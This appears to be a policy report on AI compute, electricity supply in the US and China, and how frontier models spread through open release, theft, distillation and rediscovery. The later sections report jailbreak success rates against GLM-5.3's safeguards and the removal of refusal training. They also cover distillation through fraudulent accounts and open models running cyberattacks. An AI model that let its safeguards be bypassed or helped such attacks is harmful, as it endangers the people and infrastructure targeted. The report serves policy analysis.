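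Some American companies are building in the Gulf, where governments can quickly provide land, gas, solar power and money. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with 1 GW for OpenAI. So far, export licenses have limited such projects more than electricity has. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Running 35,000 of these chips takes only about 79 MW, including cooling. Washington could approve more, but a growing share of American companies' compute would then be under foreign governments and within range of Iranian missiles.

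### Dependence on Chinese equipment

Several of these remedies depend on Chinese factories. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and nearly all of the cheap iron-based cells used in most grid batteries. American factories are expanding, but many still import cells or materials from China. In October 2025 China announced export controls on high-energy batteries and some battery materials, then suspended them as part of the trade truce. The controls on finished batteries would not have covered most grid batteries, which store less energy per kilogram, but the controls on materials could have affected factories outside China.

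Wood Mackenzie expected imports to meet about 80% of American demand for large transformers in 2025, but most of those imports come from Mexico, South Korea, Canada and Europe. China matters more for smaller equipment and parts. Security officials worry that Chinese equipment could allow hidden access to the grid. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Replacing Chinese suppliers would reduce both this risk and the reliance on Chinese supply, but buyers would wait longer for other suppliers' equipment.

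### Can the United States pay its way through?

Epoch AI argued in late 2025 that power would probably not stop American AI companies, because they could afford to pay extra for it. PJM's prices support this. At the July 2026 price, capacity for a 1 GW site costs about $119 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of what a year's delay would cost in idle chips. But Microsoft has plenty of money, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, still said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

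PJM tested how its July auction would have turned out without the price cap. Most of the region would have paid $554.72 per megawatt-day and the total cost would have risen by $13.3 billion, but PJM would have gained only 77 MW. This appears to be strong evidence that higher prices cannot bring in more power. Julia Hoos of the analysts Aurora Energy drew a similar conclusion from the actual result. She said in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity".

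However, PJM held the auction only 23 months before the plants had to be ready, instead of the usual three years or more. It also reused the offers that owners had made under the cap, so the simulation could not show who else might have made an offer. The emergency purchase is a better test. At the maximum average price of $555, a plant would earn about $3 million per megawatt over 15 years, while a gas plant costs $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt to build at 2025 prices. If few developers make offers on those terms, the obstacle is probably turbines, permits or grid connections. The test will be weaker if PJM needs only 630 MW.

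Other evidence would help show whether power or chips are the binding limit. A power shortage should leave finished chips piling up in warehouses and increase the premium for sites with power, while a chip shortage should leave buildings with power standing empty. Nadella's remark fits a power shortage, but the largest sites keep growing fast, so the richest developers are still getting power.

A developer that pays extra for a turbine moves ahead of another buyer, but national supply grows only when manufacturers build more turbines. GE Vernova planned to raise its output from about 20 GW a year to 24 GW by 2028. Until such expansions are complete, batteries and flexible demand can probably add more usable power than higher bids for the same turbines.

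## What China's electricity supply does and does not give it

Chinese AI companies could power many more good chips than they can get, which is the opposite of Microsoft's problem. OpenAI has warned Washington about an "electron gap" with China, although it also wants faster approval for new American power plants, whose electricity it would use. The gap is real, but the most quoted figures exaggerate how much of China's electricity a data center could rely on.

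### The two systems compared

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Factories use most of it, and China generates less than 60% as much per person as the United States. Its consumption rose 5% that year (S&P Global, *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*, 2026). Officials expect it to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030 (Xinhua, *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh*, 2026). Each year's increase would be more than three times what all American data centers used in 2023.

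China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects it to add more than 3,400 GW over the following five years, almost six times the American figure (Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, 2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | About 4,400 TWh |
| The same, as average output | 1,210 GW | About 500 GW |
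| Installed capacity | 3,890 GW (end of 2025) | About 1,200 GW (end of 2024) |
| Forecast additions over five years | 3,400 GW | About 600 GW |
| Growth in demand | 5% in 2025 | Rising after two decades of almost no growth |
| Industrial power bills | About 30% lower | |

The Chinese government's target is much lower than BloombergNEF's forecast. Its power plan for 2026–2030 would raise capacity by about 1,500 GW to 5,400 GW, a slower pace of building than in 2025. But China has beaten such targets before, reaching its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity six years early, so the actual figure may well fall between the target and the forecast.

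Some Chinese data centers pay far less for electricity than the industrial average. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) cites a Washington Post calculation that puts their price at about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1 GW site paying that price would save about $610 million a year compared with one paying 10 cents. Filling the site with Huawei's 950DT chips would cost about $2.1 billion a year over five years.

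### What 543 GW produces

Nameplate capacity is the most a plant can produce. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and wind turbines often turn slowly or not at all. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts the two at 22% of China's generation. Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) gives 1,200 GW of solar and 640 GW of wind at the end of 2025, up from about 1,410 GW in total a year earlier. Together these figures give the average output:

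- Electricity produced: 22% × 10,600 TWh ≈ 2,330 TWh, or 266 GW on average
- Capacity, averaged over the year: about 1,620 GW
- Output as a share of capacity: 266 ÷ 1,620 ≈ 16%

Wind and solar made up 80% of the generating capacity China added in 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu. Those 434 GW of capacity produce about 70 GW on average. Most of the other 109 GW comes from coal or gas plants. If that 109 GW runs half the time, it adds about 55 GW, bringing the average output of all 543 GW to roughly 125 GW.

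That is still about 1,100 TWh a year, twice the growth in consumption in 2025, so much of the new supply replaces coal. The International Energy Agency reports that China's coal-fired output fell in 2025.

With the same mix, BloombergNEF's 3,400 GW would generate about 780 GW on average, more than the United States generates today. But Chinese demand is likely to grow by only about 340 GW over the five years, so coal and gas plants would have to run much less, or a lot of the new power would go to waste.

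### Is China's reserve margin really 80–100%?

China's reserve margin is also much smaller than it looks. David Fishman, a power consultant based in Shanghai, told Roytburg (2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*) that the margin has never fallen below 80–100% nationwide, compared with about 15% on a typical American grid.

Fishman's figure is a little low if measured by nameplate capacity. Xinhua reported that demand reached a record 1,553 GW in July 2026, and China's capacity at the start of that year, 3,890 GW, was 150% above that peak. American planners, however, usually count only the wind and solar power they expect to be available when demand is highest. Without any wind or solar, China's margin falls to 32%. Even that overstates the margin, because hydropower depends on rainfall and some plants are always closed for repairs.

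In its power plan, the Chinese government uses a stricter measure, "supply adequacy". It puts the national figure below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 for 2030. The plan does not define the term, but it is probably dependable supply divided by peak demand. If so, China's dependable supply exceeded peak demand by less than 10% in 2025, a margin no better than a typical American grid's.

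Recent history supports the lower figure. China rationed power to factories in 2021, when coal ran short, and again in 2022, when a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. In both years, China's nameplate capacity was about twice its peak demand.

Supply has improved since then, and no province had to ration power during the July 2026 records. But few of the new plants can run whenever they are needed. China added about 400 GW of generating capacity in the year to June 2026. An energy official told National Business Daily that the country added just over 40 GW of firm or adjustable capacity in the first half of 2026.

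**Coal covers most of the difference.** China had 1,510 GW of thermal plants, mostly coal-fired, in October 2025, according to Mysteel (2025). If they all ran at once, they could almost meet the record peak alone. Over a year, coal and gas plants average a little under half their capacity. Raising that by eight percentage points would produce about 1,000 TWh more a year, but would also burn more fuel and cause more pollution. Fishman calls this "not preferable" but "doable" if AI demand grows faster than renewables.

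This reserve is large over a year but much smaller on a hot evening, when the coal plants are already in heavy use. A new data center adds to that peak unless it can reduce its power use at those times, so China still has to build firm capacity for it. Planners want to limit coal, but the percentages in their power plan imply up to 400 GW of extra fossil capacity by 2030. They also expect to more than double battery capacity, to 300 GW.

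### How the state brings power to data centers

Two central agencies set five-year targets, and two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, build most of the network. These companies can build lines before customers have signed contracts, because they do not need a quick return. China plans to spend 5 trillion yuan (about $730 billion) on its grid over five years, according to Zheng, and has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. China's five-year energy plan of June 2026 was the first to include AI's demand for power (DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan*, 2026).

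China's best sites for wind and solar are in the north and west, far from the big eastern cities, so their power must travel long distances. For the same power, doubling a line's voltage halves the current and cuts the energy lost as heat by three-quarters. China therefore runs many of its longest lines at 800,000 volts or more, using direct current. Planners want to raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030.

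China's transmission lines cannot carry all of its wind and solar power. Reuters reported that grid operators discarded 6.6% of the country's solar output in the first half of 2025, and 34% in Tibet. Planners now accept a national loss of about 10% of wind and solar output. If wind and solar supply 30% of China's electricity in 2030, as the energy plan requires, a 10% loss would waste about 450 TWh a year.

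The "East Data, West Computing" program, which began in 2021, directs large data centers to eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou, to put them closer to the power supply. The reasoning is that sending data across the country is cheaper than sending electricity. A 2024 government plan called for at least 60% of new computing capacity to go to the hub regions by the end of 2025. Electricity use at the hubs has grown by about 40% a year for three years, and by 66.5% a year in Inner Mongolia, according to the People's Daily. New data centers at the hubs are supposed to get more than 80% of their power from renewable sources, which some can do through a private line from a wind or solar farm.

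**Subsidies for using Chinese chips.** The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Sites with foreign chips did not qualify. Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. At half price, the electricity for a chip that needs 50% more still costs a quarter less than an H20's at full price (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). If power normally costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the discount saves about $820 a year on a Huawei 950DT, or a fifth of the chip's yearly cost, so it is also a substantial subsidy for Huawei.

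### How much electricity Chinese data centers use

China's data centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption (Liao's *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, 2026). This is an average of 19 GW and includes ordinary computing as well as AI. American data centers used slightly more in 2023. A narrower Chinese category, internet data services, used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier (Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand*, 2026).

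China's National Energy Administration expects data centers to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of the country's total electricity use. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 774 TWh, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), though an earlier Wood Mackenzie forecast was 479 TWh. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centers' share of US electricity use could reach 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

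Growing from 170 to 800 TWh means adding about 126 TWh a year, a fifth of the expected growth in all Chinese electricity use. The country can probably manage that, but some places will struggle. In northern Hebei, near Beijing, data centers already use more than 10% of the electricity. Wang Zesen, a State Grid researcher there, says in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) that a high-voltage connection takes at least three to five years. That is as long as in much of the United States. Most provinces may not have this problem, and Fishman told Bloomberg that connecting new data centers is "a non-issue in China".

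### Why China does not have more AI computing

The main reason is the shortage of chips. The 950DT chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need only about 0.6 GW, including cooling. The combined average output of the power plants China added in 2025 is about 200 times that.

China has also built data centers that few customers want. Some were running at as little as 20% of capacity in 2025, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Developers had rushed to build in the western provinces despite the slow connections there, and many sites have older chips poorly suited to training a large model.

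Officials knew about the empty space before that. In the 2024 plan, they told cities not to start new clusters if existing data centers had filled less than half their racks after a year. The rule does not cover every idle site, because a full rack can still contain unused chips.

Chinese companies also invest less than American companies. The research firm Bernstein expects them to spend $147 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027, less than analysts expect Amazon alone to spend on all its investments that year. Part of this difference is due to the chip shortage, which limits how many chips Chinese companies can buy.

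### What chip output would make power decisive?

People who think electricity will favor China can accept this and still argue that the chip shortage won't last. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, argues in Zheng's article that China's ability to build cheap power supply quickly could help it get around the American chip controls.

A cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips opened in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) estimates that the cluster could handle 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used only to run models. On that estimate, one to two million such chips could meet all of today's demand. Bernstein expects China's supply of weaker chips for running models to exceed demand by 2028.

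China's chip output would have to grow many times over before power became the limit. A million of Huawei's 950DT chips need about 1.9 GW, including cooling. The 126 TWh a year that officials expect to add for computing averages 14 GW, enough for 7.7 million of these chips. That is 24 times the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Below that level of chip output, building more power plants does little to increase how much AI China can run.

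Power would be decisive if American companies had chips they could not plug in, while China had enough chips to match them and could power them all. Suppose the United States adds 10 GW of AI data centers a year, roughly the pace the Department of Energy assumed in 2025, and fills them with Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so matching that computing power would take more than 10 GW a year:

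| Measure to match | 950DTs a year | Power added a year | Multiple of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data moved in and out of memory | 13 million | 24 GW | 40 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 22 million | 41 GW | 68 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 50 million | 94 GW | 157 |

The memory figure, 13 million chips a year, is a rough threshold for running models. Training depends more on arithmetic and would take 22 to 50 million a year. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would pass 13 million in about 2032 and 50 million in about 2034. Other Chinese chipmakers could bring those dates forward, but Nvidia's chips will also improve.

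China could probably supply 24 GW a year. Supplying 94 GW would take three-quarters of the average output of all the generating capacity it built in 2025, and demand outside data centers is growing by about 54 GW a year, so with chips this inefficient, even China would run short of power.

Better chips would therefore help China more than extra power plants. If Huawei's chips doubled their performance per watt relative to Nvidia's, the 94 GW would fall to 47 GW. Every threshold in the table would also halve if the United States could add only 5 GW a year.

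## How advanced models spread, and what can slow them

A country needs fewer chips if it can get a strong model, or most of its abilities, without repeating all the work of making it. By late 2026, anyone could download a model as capable as the best public models of a few months earlier. The speed of this spread affects how long a country's lead lasts and how soon criminals and small groups get abilities that only a few companies had at first.

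### Five routes

A model can spread through open release, theft, distillation, people and published ideas, or independent rediscovery. The compute figures below use the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, which took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still lacks | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The finished parameters | Training data, usually training code | Enough to run the model |
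| Theft of weights | The same, perhaps from an unreleased model | Data and methods, unless the thief takes those too | Enough to run the model |
| Distillation | Examples of the model's answers | The parameters, and skills the examples don't cover | About 2 × 10^22 operations, plus a base model |
| People and published ideas | Knowledge of what works | Parameters, data, chips | A full training run, but fewer experiments |
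| Rediscovery | At most, proof that it can be done | Everything else | A full training run, which gets cheaper each year |

**Open release** gives more to more people than any other way models spread, but a published model is rarely open source in the usual sense. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses that term only when the developer also releases the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. Recipients can still train the model further on their own data, which costs little and can stop it from refusing harmful requests.

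Anyone can rent the chips to run a large open model by the hour. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. A 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer were a year or less behind the frontier.

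**Theft** gives a model to one recipient rather than to everybody, as open release does, but the stolen model may be one that its developer has not released. Copying a 2.8-terabyte file takes only about six hours over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes 26 days, which leaves more time to detect the theft. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

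In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data center software. This is the best-documented AI theft on China's behalf, and it did not involve model weights. Weights can also leak without espionage. Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer might never learn of a theft. The shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

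**Distillation** means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and a developer needs only an account with access to the stronger model to do it. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill their models in violation of their terms of service.

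Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

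The accusations grew during the year. On September 8 the US National Security Agency issued an advisory about six Chinese companies, and Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven laboratories (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation later in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Some of the evidence comes from Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of them and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

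It is much harder to say how far distillation explains China's progress. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used to train the hypothetical model. Training on them once would take 10,000 chips about 80 minutes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) implies a price of $20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5's output, at which the answers would cost $640,000. Distillation is a cheap way to acquire skills that took the original developer many experiments, but it works only on a base model that has already learned most of what it knows.

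Anthropic maintains that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on this extraction. Anthropic competes with them and supports chip controls, and as EconoTimes notes, the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to those advances. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield only 300 million tokens. A few well-chosen examples can help far more than their number suggests, and DeepSeek may have collected others elsewhere, but the exchanges look more like help with particular skills than the source of a whole model.

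Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit it. The argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning, in which the weaker model has to make huge numbers of attempts, than for training on saved answers.

To limit distillation, developers can check customers' identities, share warning signs with one another and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning. These measures work less well against companies that buy conversations with the model from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route elusive. Distillation helps a follower keep up more than get ahead, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

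**People and published ideas** mainly reduce the number of experiments a developer has to run. A team that knew exactly what would work could go straight to the final training run and, in principle, skip more than three-quarters of the computing. No newcomer knows that much, but researchers who change jobs remember which ideas failed, information that companies rarely publish. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025.

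Keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories would slow the spread of advanced models less than it might seem. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. Ideas also flow in both directions. DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its R1 model to reason, and researchers in the United States soon reproduced parts of the work.

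**Rediscovery** limits how long secrecy can help. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a training run that needs 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. On 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, it would take 36 days instead of 290, even if the chips did not improve.

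### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the simplest recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

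Epoch AI found a gap twice as long in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

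Much of the difference between a three-month gap and a six-month gap comes from the date of measurement. The gap shrinks when somebody publishes a strong model, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 about seven weeks after its release, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. On GLM-5.3's release date, the same method would have given a gap of four to six months.

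The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on those with secret questions, which suggests that public scores understate how far open-weight models lag.

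Even estimates of past lags depend on the method used. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024. By SemiAnalysis's composite of four tests, that release finally closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then about 16 months old.

The gap is sometimes smaller in cybersecurity than overall. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released about six months earlier, but similar in cybersecurity to one released four months earlier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AISI, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, five months before Kimi's weights were published.

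| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, two Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
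| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

None of these figures include unreleased models, as Raschka acknowledges. A company has a working model for weeks or months before selling it, and may hold it back for longer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without help. If American companies have their best models for three months before releasing them, a measured gap of three months means a gap of six months between the best existing model and the best one anyone can download.

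The gap between the two countries grows by less than that, because Chinese companies have unreleased models too. It grows only by the extra time American companies wait before releasing theirs. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and must have used it internally before that.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla fitted curves to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks models can complete, and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

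### What attackers have done so far

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, then delayed releasing its weights by two weeks for safety work while selected security firms tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which gains if customers distrust a free competitor, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

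The weights came out at the end of August. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers are using software that security testers built to check their own defenses. It lets an AI model run an attack from start to finish. The most common of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

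The NCSC's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is less alarming than the headlines. According to Martin, the agency's specialists found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and so easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having caused the rise, but does not prove it. The NCSC attributes the low cost to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. It does not say how many attackers used each. If a large share used resellers, keeping weights private would have prevented fewer attacks than the release dates suggest.

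The events also test a prediction made in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and some commentators expected a disaster if criminals got hold of such a model. Nathan Lambert, who trains and writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published it. Later that month, so many critical security flaws emerged that people began to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument, though nervously, and distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure going down. By that standard, the autumn created much more work for those companies but was not a disaster. However, this is only three months of evidence, from models weaker than those now available to download.

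**Biological misuse.** No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on an AI model, but GLM-5.2's safeguards are also weak in this area. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models in CAISI's tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the model dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them.

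A would-be attacker needs laboratory skill as well as answers to questions. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in growing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which is no real difference, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may understate how much current models can help a beginner, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training.

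Cyberattacks happen daily, so a change in their number shows up within weeks. Biological attacks are so rare that years without one reveal little about whether the risk has doubled. A government that waited for equally good evidence about biological risk might not get it until after a catastrophe.

### Uranium can be counted

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, which has done better than people once feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Non-proliferation can work mainly because bombs require a physical material that is hard to make and can be measured. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%, so a state has to run large plants to enrich it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in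 highly enriched uranium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and compare the results with the plant's records.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Making the dangerous part | Enrich uranium in large plants | Train the model in large data centers |
| Counting it | Missing kilograms show up in the accounts | Copying leaves the original, so nothing is missing |
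| Guarding it | Vaults, seals and cameras | Computer security, until somebody publishes the weights |
| Moving it | A physical cargo | A file sent over a network |
| Using it | Each bomb explodes once | Copies can run on thousands of machines at once |
| Getting it back | South Africa dismantled its bombs, and inspectors checked | Nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |

Nuclear designs and AI model weights can both be stolen, but a thief who has the weights has much less left to do. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for enrichment machines from a European company to Pakistan. The designs were as easy to copy as any document, but Pakistan still needed years to build the plants and make the uranium. A thief with a model's weights already has the equivalent of the enriched uranium, and can make copies of it.

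AI chips are a closer match to uranium, since they are physical objects made by a few companies. But bomb-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, while millions of AI chips are used for ordinary work worldwide, and inspectors would have to find the few being misused. A frontier training run is hard to hide, but a downloaded model can run on a single server cabinet, which is easier to hide.

A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous if people fix the flaws it can find, whereas a nuclear bomb built in 1960 would destroy a city just as well today. This difference favors defenders, but it doesn't carry over to biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

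### Slowing the spread, or using the delay

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, contains the best-known plan for AI non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is better known for proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way for great powers to restrain each other. Its three-part non-proliferation plan is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, whom Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep away from dangerous models.

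The first way to slow the spread is to track AI chips as governments track nuclear material. Sellers would report who owns each chip and where it is, officials would check that it is still there, and the chip's built-in software could confirm its location or disable it for unauthorized users. This could expose smuggling and make a secret frontier training run much harder. It would do little to stop a small group from using a downloaded model, because the group might need only one rented cabinet of chips for a few hours.

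The second way to slow the spread is to protect weights and sensitive research from hackers and disloyal employees. While that security holds, it protects the most dangerous models, including unreleased ones. It can't stop the spread of weights that a company chooses to publish, and the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American security rules don't apply.

The third is to build safeguards into models and check who is using them. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers do and give biologists with proper credentials more access than other users. Most of these safeguards require the developer to control access to the model. AISI notes that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban every user, and that users can often easily undo refusal training.

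Safeguards may last longer if developers remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with text related to biological threats for small open models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Nobody has shown that the method would work for a frontier model, which might infer much of the missing material. It also depends on developers choosing to use it, and it is useless against hacking, because removing the knowledge of code that hacking requires would also make a model a worse programmer.

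Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued instead in the April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that if the cost of reaching an ability keeps falling, controls can only postpone its spread. Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to strengthen defenses. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, similarly interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries as a sign that they no longer expect to keep these abilities away from attackers and want organizations to prepare.

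The first real test of this idea came in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by the end of August GLM-5.3, which scores only slightly lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was free to download. The buffer lasted less than five months. In that time, the defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

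The value of slowing the spread of advanced models by a few months depends heavily on what defenders need to do in that time. Finding a software flaw is quicker than getting every user to install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on a web browser for about $1,000 each while repairs were on their way to users. A browser maker can shorten that wait to days, but a hospital with 15-year-old scanners cannot do much in five months, and new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could take years.

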